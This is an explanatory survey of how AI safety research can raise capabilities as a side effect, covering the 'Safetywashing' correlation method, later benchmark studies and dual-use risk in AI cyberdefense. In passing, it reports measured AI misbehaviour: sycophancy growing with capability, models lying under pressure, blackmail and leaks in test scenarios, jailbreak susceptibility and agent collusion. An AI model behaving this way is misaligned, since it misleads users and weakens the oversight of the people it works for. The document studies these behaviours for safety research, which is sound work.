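# Capability side effects of AI safety research on cyberdefense, forecasting and cooperation

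## What counts as a capability externality of systemic safety research?

AI safety research deals with serious harm from artificial intelligence, whether through accident, misuse or a loss of human control. Most of it concerns the AI system itself, including its goals, mistakes and resistance to attack. A smaller part, called systemic safety, concerns the surroundings in which people build and use the system: the computers that hold it, the institutions that make decisions about it and the other agents it interacts with. Much of systemic safety research consists of building AI applications, such as programs that detect network intruders or estimate the probability of political events. These applications may also unintentionally make AI more powerful or more dangerous, and the researchers who proposed the work worried about this early on.

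### Where systemic safety comes from

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) divides research on the safety of machine learning (ML) into four problems. Robustness is a system's ability to withstand rare events and deliberate attacks. Monitoring means detecting hazards, including malicious users and abilities hidden inside a model. Alignment means giving a system the goals people want it to have. Systemic safety addresses hazards in the system's wider setting. The influential 2016 agenda *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had dealt mainly with robustness and alignment, so *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes the 2021 scheme as a wider notion of safety.

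A year later Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, tied the four areas to a formula from ordinary hazard analysis:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

The multiplication signs only mean that the factors interact. The operator of a chemical plant can lower the risk of a leak by using milder chemicals (hazard), building far from any town (exposure) or giving workers protective clothing (vulnerability). In their mapping for AI, alignment reduces the hazard, monitoring reduces exposure to it and robustness reduces vulnerability. Systemic safety acts on all three factors, which helps explain why its projects differ so much.

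Cyberdefense counts as systemic safety research for several reasons. AI systems run alongside ordinary software, so an attacker who breaks into that software may gain control of a well-behaved AI. Some models may be too dangerous to spread, so their owners will need to keep them on computers nobody can steal them from. Hendrycks and colleagues also expected AI to make attacks cheaper, faster and stealthier, and to reduce the skill hacking requires. They therefore proposed AI that detects intruders, recognizes malicious programs and eventually repairs insecure code. They advised researchers to use only "clearly defensive" techniques.

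They argued for improving decision-making by analogy with nuclear weapons. The weapons were technically reliable, yet misunderstanding and political turbulence during the Cold War brought humanity close to catastrophe several times. Similarly, a reliable AI system is no safer than the institution that directs it. They suggested giving political leaders and military command centers forecasting systems, as well as advisory systems that point out risks, options and precedents a leader has overlooked. They called this approach speculative.

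Cooperation got a single sentence in 2021, as a possible future research area. *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a series of forum posts that Hendrycks and a co-author published in 2022, treats it as a full research area. It argues that many AI systems with different owners will have to deal with each other and with people, that such groups can get stuck in outcomes that are bad for everyone, and that a coalition of cooperative systems could restrain a single system seeking power.

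The general idea has since become mainstream. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, raised "societal resilience" to a fourth pillar of safety research and listed AI tools that favor cyber defenders among the priorities.

### General capabilities and the rule about scale

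Robustness and monitoring research can often test, guard or watch an existing model. Systemic safety research has to produce AI that is good at something, so its capability side effects are a greater worry. The *Pragmatic AI Safety* posts list the general capabilities that this research should not improve. The list includes prediction, classification, generation, data compression, efficiency, scalability, reasoning, planning, doing research and making sequences of decisions. It also includes recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves AI, and qualities any customer would want, such as helpfulness and following clear instructions. It excludes specialized skill in one application, such as climate modeling.

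This list has no criterion for settling new cases, and the three systemic areas are borderline. Forecasting world events is an application, but "general prediction" is on the list, and negotiation requires planning, which is also listed. Hendrycks and Mazeika also drew up a checklist for researchers to fill in about their own papers. It adds the rule of thumb that if general cognitive ability or education strongly predicts a skill in people, work on that skill is more likely to be work on general capability.

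A capability externality is an advance in capabilities that safety research causes as a side effect. Hendrycks and Mazeika explain it with three models. A researcher who starts with model A and wants a better score on some safety metric can build model B, which improves only that score, or model C, which improves the score and is also more capable in general. Model C's extra general capability is the externality. Hendrycks and Mazeika do not call it bad in itself, but they object that its effect on safety is mixed. A more capable system may avoid mistakes or may do more damage, so nobody can say whether model C has made the world safer. The textbook section *Safety and General Capabilities* gives the example of language models, which get better at avoiding harmful answers as they become more capable, but may also get better at deceiving people.

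The 2022 posts turn this into a rule that research areas should have minimal capability externalities when pursued at scale. One paper that slightly improves general performance changes little, but if the safety field grows to thousands of researchers who all do the same, it becomes a second capabilities field and brings forward the systems it was meant to prepare for. According to the posts, some gain in capability may be worth accepting if safety progress one day becomes impossible without it. The rule also doesn't require methods that make models weaker, because developers would be less likely to use them.

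Hendrycks and Mazeika responded to three objections. First, some researchers hold that studying long-term safety problems at all requires first advancing reasoning or truth-finding. Hendrycks and Mazeika replied that many important and neglected problems need no such advance, and that the rest of the field will supply the capabilities anyway. Second, some teams argue that they should reach powerful AI before their competitors because their motives are good. Hendrycks and Mazeika replied that a lasting lead over the whole field is highly doubtful, and that the same resources might reduce risk more if they went to safety research. Third, some fear that safety work will make models look safer than they are, so that companies deploy them earlier. Hendrycks and Mazeika replied that many companies at the time plainly had no credible safety effort, but they agreed that the field should guard against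 a false sense of security in future. However, if others will supply the capabilities anyway, as the first reply claims, then a safety team that supplies a little of the same thing has done little harm. How strict the rule should be therefore depends on what would have happened without the team, which is a factual question about each area.

In practice, researchers often meet the rule by leaving the underlying model unchanged. *Representation Engineering* (2023), a paper on reading and steering the internal states of language models, answers the checklist with the defense that its method adjusts the model's behavior while the model itself stays fixed. This defense is good but incomplete, since a fixed model can hold knowledge that its users have not managed to draw out. Hendrycks and his co-author noted in their entry on honest AI that a lie detector might uncover such knowledge and so allow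 more advanced uses of the model.

### Moving along the line and shifting it

The standard example comes from image recognition. An anomaly detector is a safety tool that flags inputs unlike any in the model's training data, so that a person can check them or the system can respond cautiously. Researchers usually score detectors by AUROC, the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen anomaly as more anomalous than a randomly chosen ordinary input; guessing gives 50%. Hendrycks and Mazeika plotted this score for a range of models against each model's accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs that was for years the main test of image classifiers.

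The points slope upward because models that classify photographs better also tend to detect anomalies better, even if nobody designed them to. A researcher can therefore report progress in anomaly detection merely by building a better classifier, which moves the point along the line but leaves the model no safer than expected for its accuracy. A method that moves the point above the line improves safety beyond what general progress would achieve. The 2022 posts also give a practical reason to want such methods: extending the line to perfect accuracy on ImageNet gives an AUROC of only about 88%. This extrapolation is rough, but it suggests that general progress alone would leave the problem unsolved.

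A little algebra separates two quantities that the picture tends to run together. Write the trend as S = a + bC, where C is accuracy and S is the anomaly score. Suppose that a new method changes accuracy by ΔC and the score by ΔS. Its gain over the trend is

ΔS − bΔC

while its externality is ΔC itself. Take an invented slope of b = 0.5. A method that adds 10 points of accuracy and 5 points of AUROC has gained nothing over the trend. One that adds 5 points of AUROC and no accuracy has gained 5 and has no externality. A third method might add 8 points of AUROC and 10 of accuracy. It beats the trend by 3 points, and yet it still carries the full 10 points of general capability.

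Whether that last method is acceptable depends on the standard. Hendrycks and Mazeika ask researchers to at least improve the balance between safety and capabilities, and ask more cautious researchers to keep ΔC near zero, so that their work is roughly orthogonal to capabilities. The method arguably meets the first standard but clearly fails the second. Hendrycks and Mazeika also want researchers to measure both numbers rather than rely on intuition. Their approach applies differential technology development, the principle of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones.

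### General and dual-use spillover

The plot can only reveal general spillover, an externality in which the research makes models better at many unrelated tasks. Training on human preferences is an example. When people compare answers to questions or pieces of code, they prefer those of smarter models, so training a model to satisfy them partly trains it to be smarter, although a developer may present this as teaching the model human values.

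Dual-use spillover is different because the same skill serves both harmful and protective ends, and general performance need not change. For example, a program that finds security holes in software can help the owner fix them or an intruder exploit them. Hendrycks and his co-author therefore limited their cyberdefense area to work that is hard to use for attack, such as detectors, and excluded automated penetration testers, which break into systems to test them. For cooperative AI, they warned of "collusion externalities", where agents that learn to work together learn to do so against everyone else.

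The two kinds of spillover need separate checks. A model might learn to write attack code while its scores on ImageNet or a test of general knowledge stay the same, so unchanged scores on general benchmarks do not rule out dual-use spillover. Conversely, a forecasting project could improve a model's general reasoning without teaching it anything specifically harmful.

A third, more indirect route is through the market. Customers buy systems that they trust, so work that makes AI safer can bring forward its deployment even if the AI is no more capable than before. The 2022 posts acknowledge this effect but call it very small compared with that of working on capabilities directly. They give no estimate, and the claim looks less secure now that companies sell AI agents that act on their own. Casper and colleagues describe worries about reliability and security as leading bottlenecks to the adoption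 of agents, and present progress on them as a help to innovation as much as a safeguard. But they also report that revenue from frontier models grew by over 400% in a year, so these worries cannot have held adoption back very much. Wider adoption also doesn't make models more capable by itself. It would be a serious capability externality only if the additional sales funded additional research into stronger models, which is plausible, but neither source measures it.

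### Two directions of influence

Safety and capability can each influence the other, and the 2022 posts assess the two directions under separate headings for every research area. "Relation to General Capabilities" covers how much general progress would help with the safety problem, and "Capabilities Externalities Analysis" covers how much progress on the safety problem would help general capabilities. Researchers developed self-supervised learning, in which a model learns from unlabeled data, mainly to make models more capable, but it also improved several measures of robustness and monitoring. Preference training is an example of work with a safety goal influencing capability.

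The answers for four areas outside systemic safety show how much the two can differ. Adversarial robustness here means resistance to inputs designed to fool a model, and power-averseness is a disposition not to gain more power than a task requires.

| Research area | Does general progress help it? | Does work on it help general progress? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial robustness | Barely | Hardly at all for images, where training against attacks lowers ordinary accuracy; adversarial texts written by people do seem to improve models generally |
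| Anomaly detection | Somewhat, but not nearly enough to solve it | Very little, since most methods leave the model fixed |
| Calibration (the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies) | Often, though some common training methods harm it | Not by default |
| Power-averseness | No, it probably makes the problem worse | No, it tends to restrict what a model can do |

General progress often improves calibration, so calibration scores may well rise with capability from one model to the next. This doesn't show that calibration research has a capability externality, because the typical method adjusts the confidence that a finished model reports and leaves its accuracy unchanged. Similarly, the slope in the anomaly-detection plot shows only how the score varies among models that differ in accuracy. Finding out how anomaly-detection research affects accuracy requires measuring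 accuracy before and after applying a particular method.

If general progress strongly improves a safety score, a project to improve that score may be unnecessary, because the improvement will come anyway. This also invites safetywashing, the presentation of a capability gain as a safety gain, which *Safetywashing* (2024) examines. If work on the score strongly improves general capability, the project may do harm. Either problem can occur without the other, and a correlation between the score and general ability is evidence only about whether the project is unnecessary.

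Most entries in the table are judgments by people who were recommending the research, although the judgments about images can be based on many published experiments. Hendrycks and his co-author judged, without measurements, that careful researchers could probably keep externalities low in cyberdefense, forecasting and cooperation.

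## How can one tell whether a safety benchmark measures general capability?

Hendrycks and Mazeika could use ImageNet accuracy to measure capability because image classifiers mostly do one thing, but no single test covers everything language models do. *Safetywashing*, a July 2024 paper by Hendrycks and eleven colleagues led by Richard Ren and Steven Basart, combined twelve tests into one capability score. It then measured how closely results on a wide range of safety benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) correlate with that score. Today's best models are far stronger than any in the paper, so its figures describe only older models. Later researchers have studied the same question with newer models, and some of their results complicate the paper's conclusions.

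### From a table of scores to one correlation

The method starts with a table in which each row is a model and each column is a benchmark of general capability. The cell B_ij holds the score of model i on benchmark j. Scores vary much more on some benchmarks than on others, and a column running from 10 to 90 would swamp one running from 70 to 80. The team therefore standardizes each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation:

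z_ij = (B_ij − mean_j) / sd_j

Every column then has mean 0 and variance 1.

The next step is principal component analysis. Picture each model as a point in a space with one dimension per benchmark. The first principal component is the direction in which this cloud of points is most spread out. In practice it is a list of weights w_j, one for each benchmark, whose squares add up to 1. If models that do well on one benchmark also tend to do well on the rest, this direction runs from the weak models to the strong ones. A model's capabilities score is its position along that direction:

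Capabilities score_i = Σ_j w_j z_ij

The score is relative. Zero means average for the models in the table, and adding new models changes everyone's score.

The team then takes a safety benchmark, turns its scale round if necessary so that higher means safer, and ranks the models twice, once by capabilities score and once by safety score. If d_i is the difference between model i's two ranks and there are n models without ties, the Spearman correlation is

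ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d_i² / (n(n² − 1))

The capabilities correlation equals 1 when the two rankings agree completely and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. It is not a percentage of anything, but the paper gives it as one, so 0.787 appears as 78.7%.

The following invented example has five models, two capability tests and two safety tests. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model do something its developer trained it to refuse.

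| Model | Knowledge test | Math test | Capabilities score | Ethics quiz | Jailbreak resistance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 40 | 20 | −1.5 | 50 | 70 |
| B | 50 | 30 | −0.5 | 58 | 40 |
| C | 60 | 10 | −1.0 | 61 | 55 |
| D | 70 | 40 | 1.0 | 72 | 75 |
| E | 80 | 50 | 2.0 | 80 | 60 |

The knowledge scores average 60, the math scores average 30, and both have a standard deviation of 14.1. Model A's standardized scores are therefore −1.41 for knowledge and −0.71 for math. When there are only two tests and they correlate positively, both weights are always 1/√2, or about 0.71, so A's capabilities score is 0.71 × (−1.41 − 0.71) = −1.5. The ordinary correlation between the two tests is 0.7, so the first component explains (1 + 0.7)/2, or 85%, of the variance.

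From weakest to strongest in capability, the models rank A, C, B, D, E. The ethics quiz ranks them A, B, C, D, E. Only B and C swap places, so Σd² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. For jailbreak resistance the order is B, C, E, A, D. A moves by three ranks, B and E by two and D by one, so Σd² = 18 and ρ = 0.1. The quiz therefore repeats the capability ranking much more closely than the jailbreak test does. However, five models are too few to establish much. Of the 120 possible orderings, five give a correlation of 0.9 or more, so a test unrelated to capability would reach that value about once in 24 tries.

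### The 2024 results

The real table covered 27 base models, trained only to predict text, and 26 chat models, trained further to follow instructions. All had publicly available weights, and they ranged from 0.5 billion to 180 billion parameters. The twelve capability tests included MMLU, which has exam questions from many subjects, and GSM8K, which has school mathematics problems. The first component explained 78.3% of the variance among base models and 70.8% among chat models. That is a lot for a single component, but the score doesn't capture nearly 30% of the variance among chat models. As a check, the team estimated the computation used to train each model and found that it had a 96.5% correlation with the capabilities score among base models.

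The team used two comparisons to judge what counts as a high correlation. Scores on the math sections of the SAT and ACT, the two American college entrance tests, correlate at 81.5%. The capability benchmarks correlate with each other at 67.5% on average among chat models. The team treated anything below 40% as low.

That line is a convention, and the sample is too small to show reliably which side of it a nearby benchmark falls on. For 26 models, a standard approximation puts the 95% interval around a measured correlation of 40% at roughly 0% to 70%. Even that interval is too narrow, because the approximation assumes the models are independent, and eight of the chat models are different sizes of one family, Qwen-1.5. Benchmarks with correlations of around 80% are much easier to classify, since the same approximation gives an interval of about 60% to 90%.

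The results for chat models ran from strongly positive to strongly negative:

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Capabilities correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| ANLI | Judging how sentences relate, on examples chosen to fool older models | 81.5% |
| TruthfulQA | Choosing true answers over popular misconceptions | 81.2% |
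| MT-Bench | Giving answers in conversation that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| GCG | Resisting jailbreaks that an optimization program generates | −28.4% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting jailbreaks that people wrote | −31.4% |
| TAP | Resisting jailbreaks that another model writes and refines | −42.8% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding power-seeking and harm in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user wants | −66.8% |

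Around half of the benchmarks the team examined correlated highly with general capability, including ETHICS, which Hendrycks had helped to create. The team suggested that ETHICS tests knowledge of what is right, while MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure propensity, meaning what a model tends to do. But it advised against relying on this distinction without measuring the correlation, because even benchmarks with the same label can differ. ANLI and the jailbreak tests are both called tests of adversarial robustness but have opposite results. Another robustness benchmark, AdvGLUE, adds typos, paraphrases and other attacks to an older language test called GLUE. The attacks hardly changed what the test measured, since AdvGLUE's correlation is 65.5%, against 61.7% for the same parts of GLUE without them.

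The bias benchmark BBQ has two halves that correlate differently with general capability. In the ambiguous half, the correct answer is that the passage doesn't say, and the correlation is −37.3%. The other half supplies the missing facts and serves as a control, and its correlation is 76.8%. Google DeepMind nevertheless used this control as a safety metric for its Gemma models, so a model could appear less biased just because it was better at reading short passages.

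A safety benchmark can be related to capability even when the correlation is negative. The correlation of −66.8% for sycophancy means that capability predicts the score fairly well, and that stronger models tended to be more sycophantic.

The team reported that base models gave much the same results as chat models. This held for QuALITY, which had a correlation of 90.5% among base models, but not for some other benchmarks. The ambiguous half of BBQ had a correlation of 30.8% among base models and −37.3% among chat models. For CrowS-Pairs, a test of stereotypes, the correlation was −31.6% among base models and 28.5% among chat models, and for resistance to TAP attacks it was −78.7% and −42.8%. Chat training can evidently weaken a correlation or reverse its sign, so a benchmark's capabilities correlation depends on which models are tested.

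The study did not test any benchmarks of cyberdefense, event forecasting or cooperation. Its closest tests scored models' hacking knowledge and their handling of risky code, which it treated as dangers to suppress. The percentages above therefore cannot be used as measurements for those three areas.

### The bitter lesson

Ren's team based a research policy on these results and named it after Richard Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Sutton had observed that computation keeps getting cheaper, and that methods that can use more of it eventually overtake methods designed for a fixed amount. The team reasoned that if a safety property closely follows capability, developers will improve it by building larger models, which they intend to do anyway. It concluded that safety researchers should work on properties that stay flat or get worse as models grow. On the 2024 figures, sycophancy is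 a good problem to work on and popular misconceptions are a poor one.

The team also applied the argument to safety techniques, which in its view deserve credit for making a property improve with scale as well as for any immediate gain in score. If developers adopted a training method that made jailbreak resistance grow with capability, researchers could move on to other problems. A high correlation can therefore be a sign of successful safety work. But researchers cannot tell from the correlation alone whether a safety method produced it or the property was part of general capability all along. If a method produced it, the property might stop improving once developers dropped that method.

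The argument is strong if several premises hold. The benchmark must measure the property people care about, but a model that knows which popular beliefs are false, for example, may still lie. The trend must also continue until performance is high enough. In the anomaly-detection example, perfect accuracy on ImageNet would still have left the detectors at about 88%. Finally, the improvement must come before the harm. If a model makes half as many mistakes, developers may give it far more responsibility, so the remaining mistakes could do more damage in total. The team itself acknowledged that AI doesn't necessarily become safer as it becomes more capable.

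### Why a correlation does not reveal side effects

A capabilities correlation compares different models with each other, so it contains no information about the externalities of a particular piece of research.

In the invented example, suppose one group trains model C on moral dilemmas and raises its quiz score from 61 to 85, while its knowledge and math scores stay at 60 and 10. This work has no capability externality, even though the quiz had a correlation of 0.9 with capability. Suppose another group raises model B's jailbreak resistance from 40 to 65 by teaching it to reason at length about each request, and its math score also rises from 30 to 45. That work has a considerable externality, which one would not have predicted from the jailbreak benchmark's correlation of 0.1.

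*Safetywashing* mostly limits itself to the justified conclusion that gains in capability can pass for gains in safety, but it goes further on scalable oversight, the attempt to supervise AI on tasks that people cannot judge unaided. Researchers in this area often use QuALITY and GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions on which scores have a 77.7% correlation with general capability. *Safetywashing* concludes that many of the methods are "repackaged approaches to general capability enhancement". The correlations don't support this. An oversight experiment can keep the model fixed and test whether a new procedure helps a weaker judge reach the truth more often. The model's own accuracy on the questions depends heavily on its capability, but the judge's improvement is a different quantity, which the paper didn't measure. *Safetywashing* also notes that researchers increasingly use the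 term "scalable oversight" for work on step-by-step feedback and mathematics. This is better evidence for its claim, but it concerns how people use the label.

The team's best defense is that once a benchmark that follows capability becomes popular, the easiest way to get a better score is to use a stronger model. Companies that want to look responsible and researchers who want safety grants then have a reason to do so. Researchers could agree to keep the model fixed whenever they compare safety methods, but the team considers such norms weak. In early work on blurred and noisy images, researchers scored robustness with metrics that controlled for a model's general accuracy, but later researchers moved away from those metrics. Safety benchmarks can therefore encourage capability research, though it is unclear how much they add, because developers already have plenty of ordinary capability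 benchmarks to compete on.

The incentive exists only where people try to raise the score. When the team published the paper, they explained that they had such "hill-climbing" benchmarks in mind, as distinct from diagnostic benchmarks, which show whether a model has reached some level of ability, such as enough to be dangerous. A diagnostic benchmark should track capability, so a high correlation is not a flaw. The same questions can serve either purpose, and the objection applies only when they are used for hill-climbing.

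Capability may not be the cause of stronger models' high safety scores, since these models also tend to be newer and may come from richer companies that spend more on safety training. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared the capability of 41 models from 12 developers, measured by MMLU and GPQA, with their resistance to jailbreaks and their avoidance of blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. Among models from the same developer, the correlations varied in sign and averaged 26% for jailbreaks and −14% for blackmail and leaks. Models with similar capability differed in safety from one developer to another. The averages are rough because only six developers had enough models for the calculation, but the results suggest that a company's choices affect safety scores a good deal.

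### Correlation, slope and spread

According to a diagram in the 2024 paper, a benchmark is most open to safetywashing if it has both a high correlation with capability and a high slope, meaning that the score climbs steeply as capability rises. After publication, a reader asked what the slope adds. For a straight line fitted to the points,

slope = correlation × (spread of safety scores / spread of capabilities scores)

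where spread means standard deviation. (The formula uses the ordinary correlation, so it is only a guide for the rank correlation in the paper.) The capability scores are the same for every benchmark, so once the correlation is known, the slope contributes only the spread of the safety scores. The reader suggested reporting that spread directly. Alternatively, the team could report the slope alone, since what matters for safetywashing is how much the score rises when capability does.

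One of the paper's authors replied that the team had focused on correlations to have a standard figure for all benchmarks, and agreed that spread was the more natural description. If all models score between 60 and 62, in perfect order of capability, the correlation is 100%. But a technique that adds 15 points has a far larger effect than the differences in capability between those models, so its effect could not be mistaken for that of capability. The author thought that this usually, but not always, holds in practice, and added that a benchmark can have a small spread for reasons unrelated to its quality.

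One such reason is that nearly every model passes. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that 67 of 77 models scored above 0.95 out of 1 on a benchmark called Anthropic Red Team. A rank correlation would rank those 67 models by tiny differences in score. The correlation could be high or low without having any practical importance, so it is hard to interpret unless the range of scores is reported too.

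### Newer models and other tests

Ren's team warned that the correlations it measured between safety benchmarks and general capability would change as models improved, as had already happened with TruthfulQA. Among early language models, larger ones did worse on TruthfulQA because they repeated popular misconceptions more often. The trend reversed with still larger models, and by 2024 the correlation was 81.2%. The team thought it reasonable to expect the same reversal for sycophancy. If that happens, the bitter-lesson argument will become a reason to drop research on sycophancy, which it supported in 2024.

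Some changes in correlation come from the choice of models. Wang and colleagues at first had scores for seven models on two tests for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with tools. R-Judge tests whether a model can tell if a record of an agent's actions is unsafe, and AgentHarm tests whether a model will carry out harmful tasks. Models that were better at recognizing harmless records seemed to be worse at avoiding harmful tasks, with a correlation of −64%. With 18 models, the correlation was 2%. When Wang and colleagues drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 50%, positive or negative.

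Their correlations with capability were also unstable. Among 21 models from 2024 and 2025, more capable models tended to do worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks, with a correlation of −44%, but in a larger group of 40 the correlation was only −16%. For jailbreak resistance, the correlation was 8% in the smaller group and 34% in the larger one, whereas all the jailbreak tests in the 2024 study had correlated negatively with capability. These estimates are too uncertain to firmly establish either change, and the jailbreak prompts differed from those used in 2024. Still, the old negative values may not describe current models.

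A safety benchmark's correlation with capability also depends on its scoring rule. R-Judge results correlate with MMLU at 71% if the score averages a model's success on safe and unsafe records, but at 16% if it counts only success on the safe ones. R-Judge's official metric, F1, combines the share of unsafe records a model flags with the share of its flags that are correct. A program that called every record unsafe would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models that gave valid answers, despite having no capability or judgment about safety. AgentHarm counts a model as safe if it attempts a harmful task and fails, so incompetence can raise a model's safety score and lower the benchmark's correlation with capability.

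*Safetywashing* recommended designing benchmarks that separate a safety property from capability. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tried this for honesty in *The MASK Benchmark*. They gave a model a reason to misstate a fact, for example while writing a press statement. They then asked it about the same fact several times in neutral terms to find out what it believed. A model lies if its statement under pressure contradicts its belief, and it is inaccurate if its belief is false. Across 27 models answering the same set of questions, accuracy correlated with training computation at 87.3%, while honesty correlated with it at −59.9%.

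This is good evidence that truthfulness benchmarks had been measuring knowledge. The fall in honesty is harder to interpret because the honesty score is the share of cases without a lie, including cases where a model evaded the question or had no consistent belief. A weak model knows little and so has fewer beliefs to contradict, which may explain part of the negative correlation. Defining honesty separately from accuracy doesn't make the score fully independent of capability.

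In the broadest follow-up, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (September 2026) ran 53 models on 56 capability and safety benchmarks. They excluded four benchmarks that showed too little difference between models and four with formatting problems, leaving 48 for analysis. They then grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is supposed to measure and tested whether those in the same group rank models similarly. Safety benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior were more strongly related to capability benchmarks than to each other. For privacy and unsafe behavior, the relation to capability was negative. The overall findings held when the researchers separately analyzed models from before and after October 2024, which suggests that the central worry of 2024 was not limited to one generation of models.

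The two studies disagree somewhat on bias. *Safetywashing* had judged its main bias benchmarks not prone to safetywashing, but Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlates more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. In one of their examples, a model is told that Maria and John often go to the gym and is asked who is strong. It may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. This matters in practice because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for new commercial models.

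Desai and colleagues also found that a shared scoring format may explain some high correlations. Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. Most of the twelve capability tests in the 2024 study are multiple-choice, as are ETHICS, QuALITY and the main version of TruthfulQA, while the jailbreak tests require free answers. Format may therefore explain part of the difference between the jailbreak tests' correlations and those of the other three benchmarks. The TruthfulQA results weakly support this. When chat models wrote their own answers, the correlation for truthfulness was 32.8%, compared with 81.2% for multiple choice, but it rose to 72.9% when the score also required answers to be informative. Format cannot explain everything, because MT-Bench uses free answers and had a correlation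 of 78.7%.

A low correlation doesn't establish that a benchmark measures safety either. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues collected answers from up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks and looked for the smallest number of underlying traits that could explain the differences. One trait explained 47% of the variance, and three explained 77%. They named these three traits refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. HarmBench, which supplies the harmful requests in the 2024 jailbreak tests, falls under refusal strictness. Models that did well on it tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether a model answers harmless requests that look harmful. A model can thus raise its HarmBench score by refusing more requests of every kind, without becoming more capable.

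## Does AI for cyberdefense also make AI better at attacking?

Most software contains vulnerabilities, which are mistakes that let an outsider make it do things its owner never intended. An exploit is input or code that takes advantage of a vulnerability. Language models have become much better at writing exploits and at finding vulnerabilities, the second of which helps both owners and intruders. Some defensive work doesn't help intruders in this way. The developer of one of the strongest models also says that its hacking skill came from general progress in coding and reasoning, which would limit how much defensive research contributed to it.

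### Which tasks attackers share

Cyberdefense consists of several quite different tasks, and their value to an attacker varies a great deal.

| Defensive task | Value to an attacker |
| --- | --- |
| Detecting intrusions and malicious programs | Little, except for checking in advance whether a defender would notice an attack |
| Finding flaws | As much as to a defender |
| Confirming that a flaw is real | High, since the most convincing proof is a working exploit |
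| Writing patches | Little in itself, but a published patch can reveal the flaw |
| Rewriting code in safer languages | Almost none, since attackers cannot replace other people's code |
| Proving code correct | Little, though a failed proof may point to a flaw |

Safer languages prevent many, but not all, of the memory errors that cause some of the worst vulnerabilities. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a memory flaw in a program written in such a language. The flaw was possible because even these languages let programmers turn off the protection where they need direct access to the hardware. A proof of correctness goes further by showing that a program meets a formal description of how it should behave, although that description may be wrong.

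Rewriting code and proving it correct have little dual-use spillover, which makes them attractive to fund. But they require skill in programming and mathematical reasoning, which are general capabilities. Training a new model to do them may therefore cause more general spillover than training a small intrusion detector. Funders can face a tradeoff between reducing dual-use spillover and reducing general spillover.

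Confirming that a reported flaw is real is the hardest task to classify as defense or attack. Volunteers maintain much of the open-source software that other programs rely on, and worthless AI-written bug reports take up a lot of their time. A working exploit proves that a report is genuine. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) attributes the low number of false alarms from Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, partly to its skill at writing exploits. So a model that could find flaws but not exploit them would be somewhat worse at defense. But defenders often don't need a working exploit, because an input that crashes the program is enough to prove many flaws.

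### The 2022 condition and the AI Cyber Challenge

Hendrycks and his co-author summed up their condition for cyberdefense research as "detectors and not automated pentesters". Their post also lists the criticism that the area will do good only if funders strongly discourage "gain-of-function attack capabilities". "Gain-of-function" comes from biology, where some researchers make a germ more dangerous to study it. They did not necessarily endorse every criticism they listed, but this one fits their condition. They were less worried about spillover into general AI capabilities, since much of the work is engineering that doesn't change the underlying model.

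The condition was always slightly less clear than the slogan. The same post's examples of existing work in the area include programs that automatically find and patch software flaws. These programs neither detect intruders nor do penetration testing, and an attacker can use the part that finds flaws.

From 2023 to 2025, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a very large program in which competitors had to build systems that find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. Forty-two teams took part in the semifinal and seven reached the final. DARPA did not present the challenge as AI safety research, but it is a good test of whether anyone can automate the search for flaws without encouraging attacks.

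Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analyzed the final in *SoK*, using the teams' code and the organizers' records. The seven systems ran for about 143 hours on software such as the file-transfer tool curl and the network analyzer Wireshark. Each team had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for access to language models. The organizers planted 63 flaws. Most were handmade imitations of old flaws, so that a model could not succeed by remembering a published answer.

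Teams earned up to 6 points for a patch that removed a flaw and left the program working, up to 2 for an input that proved the flaw existed, usually by crashing the program, and up to 1 for correctly judging someone else's bug report. Later submissions earned fewer points, and the slowest earned half. The organizers tested each patch with the attacking inputs from all seven teams. In DARPA's previous contest of this type, the Cyber Grand Challenge of 2014 to 2016, teams had written exploits to use against each other.

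The seven finalists together found 54 of the planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37% and 25%. The finalists also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted and wrote 11 patches for real flaws. One system working on unprepared software would probably find a smaller share, because these totals combine all seven systems and the organizers had prepared every project with entry points for testing. The real flaws are better evidence of practical value, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that the finalists found another 83 during a follow-up prize program that ended in March 2026.

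DARPA's best-known figure is an average cost of about $152 per task. The agency compared this with bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay for reported flaws, which can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars. But DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives $152 as the cost of one successful submission, which could be just a correct verdict on an existing report. The teams spent about $359,000 in total, or roughly $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws they patched. This overstates the cost of running one system, because seven teams were working on the same flaws, but it is a fairer figure to compare with bounties than $152.

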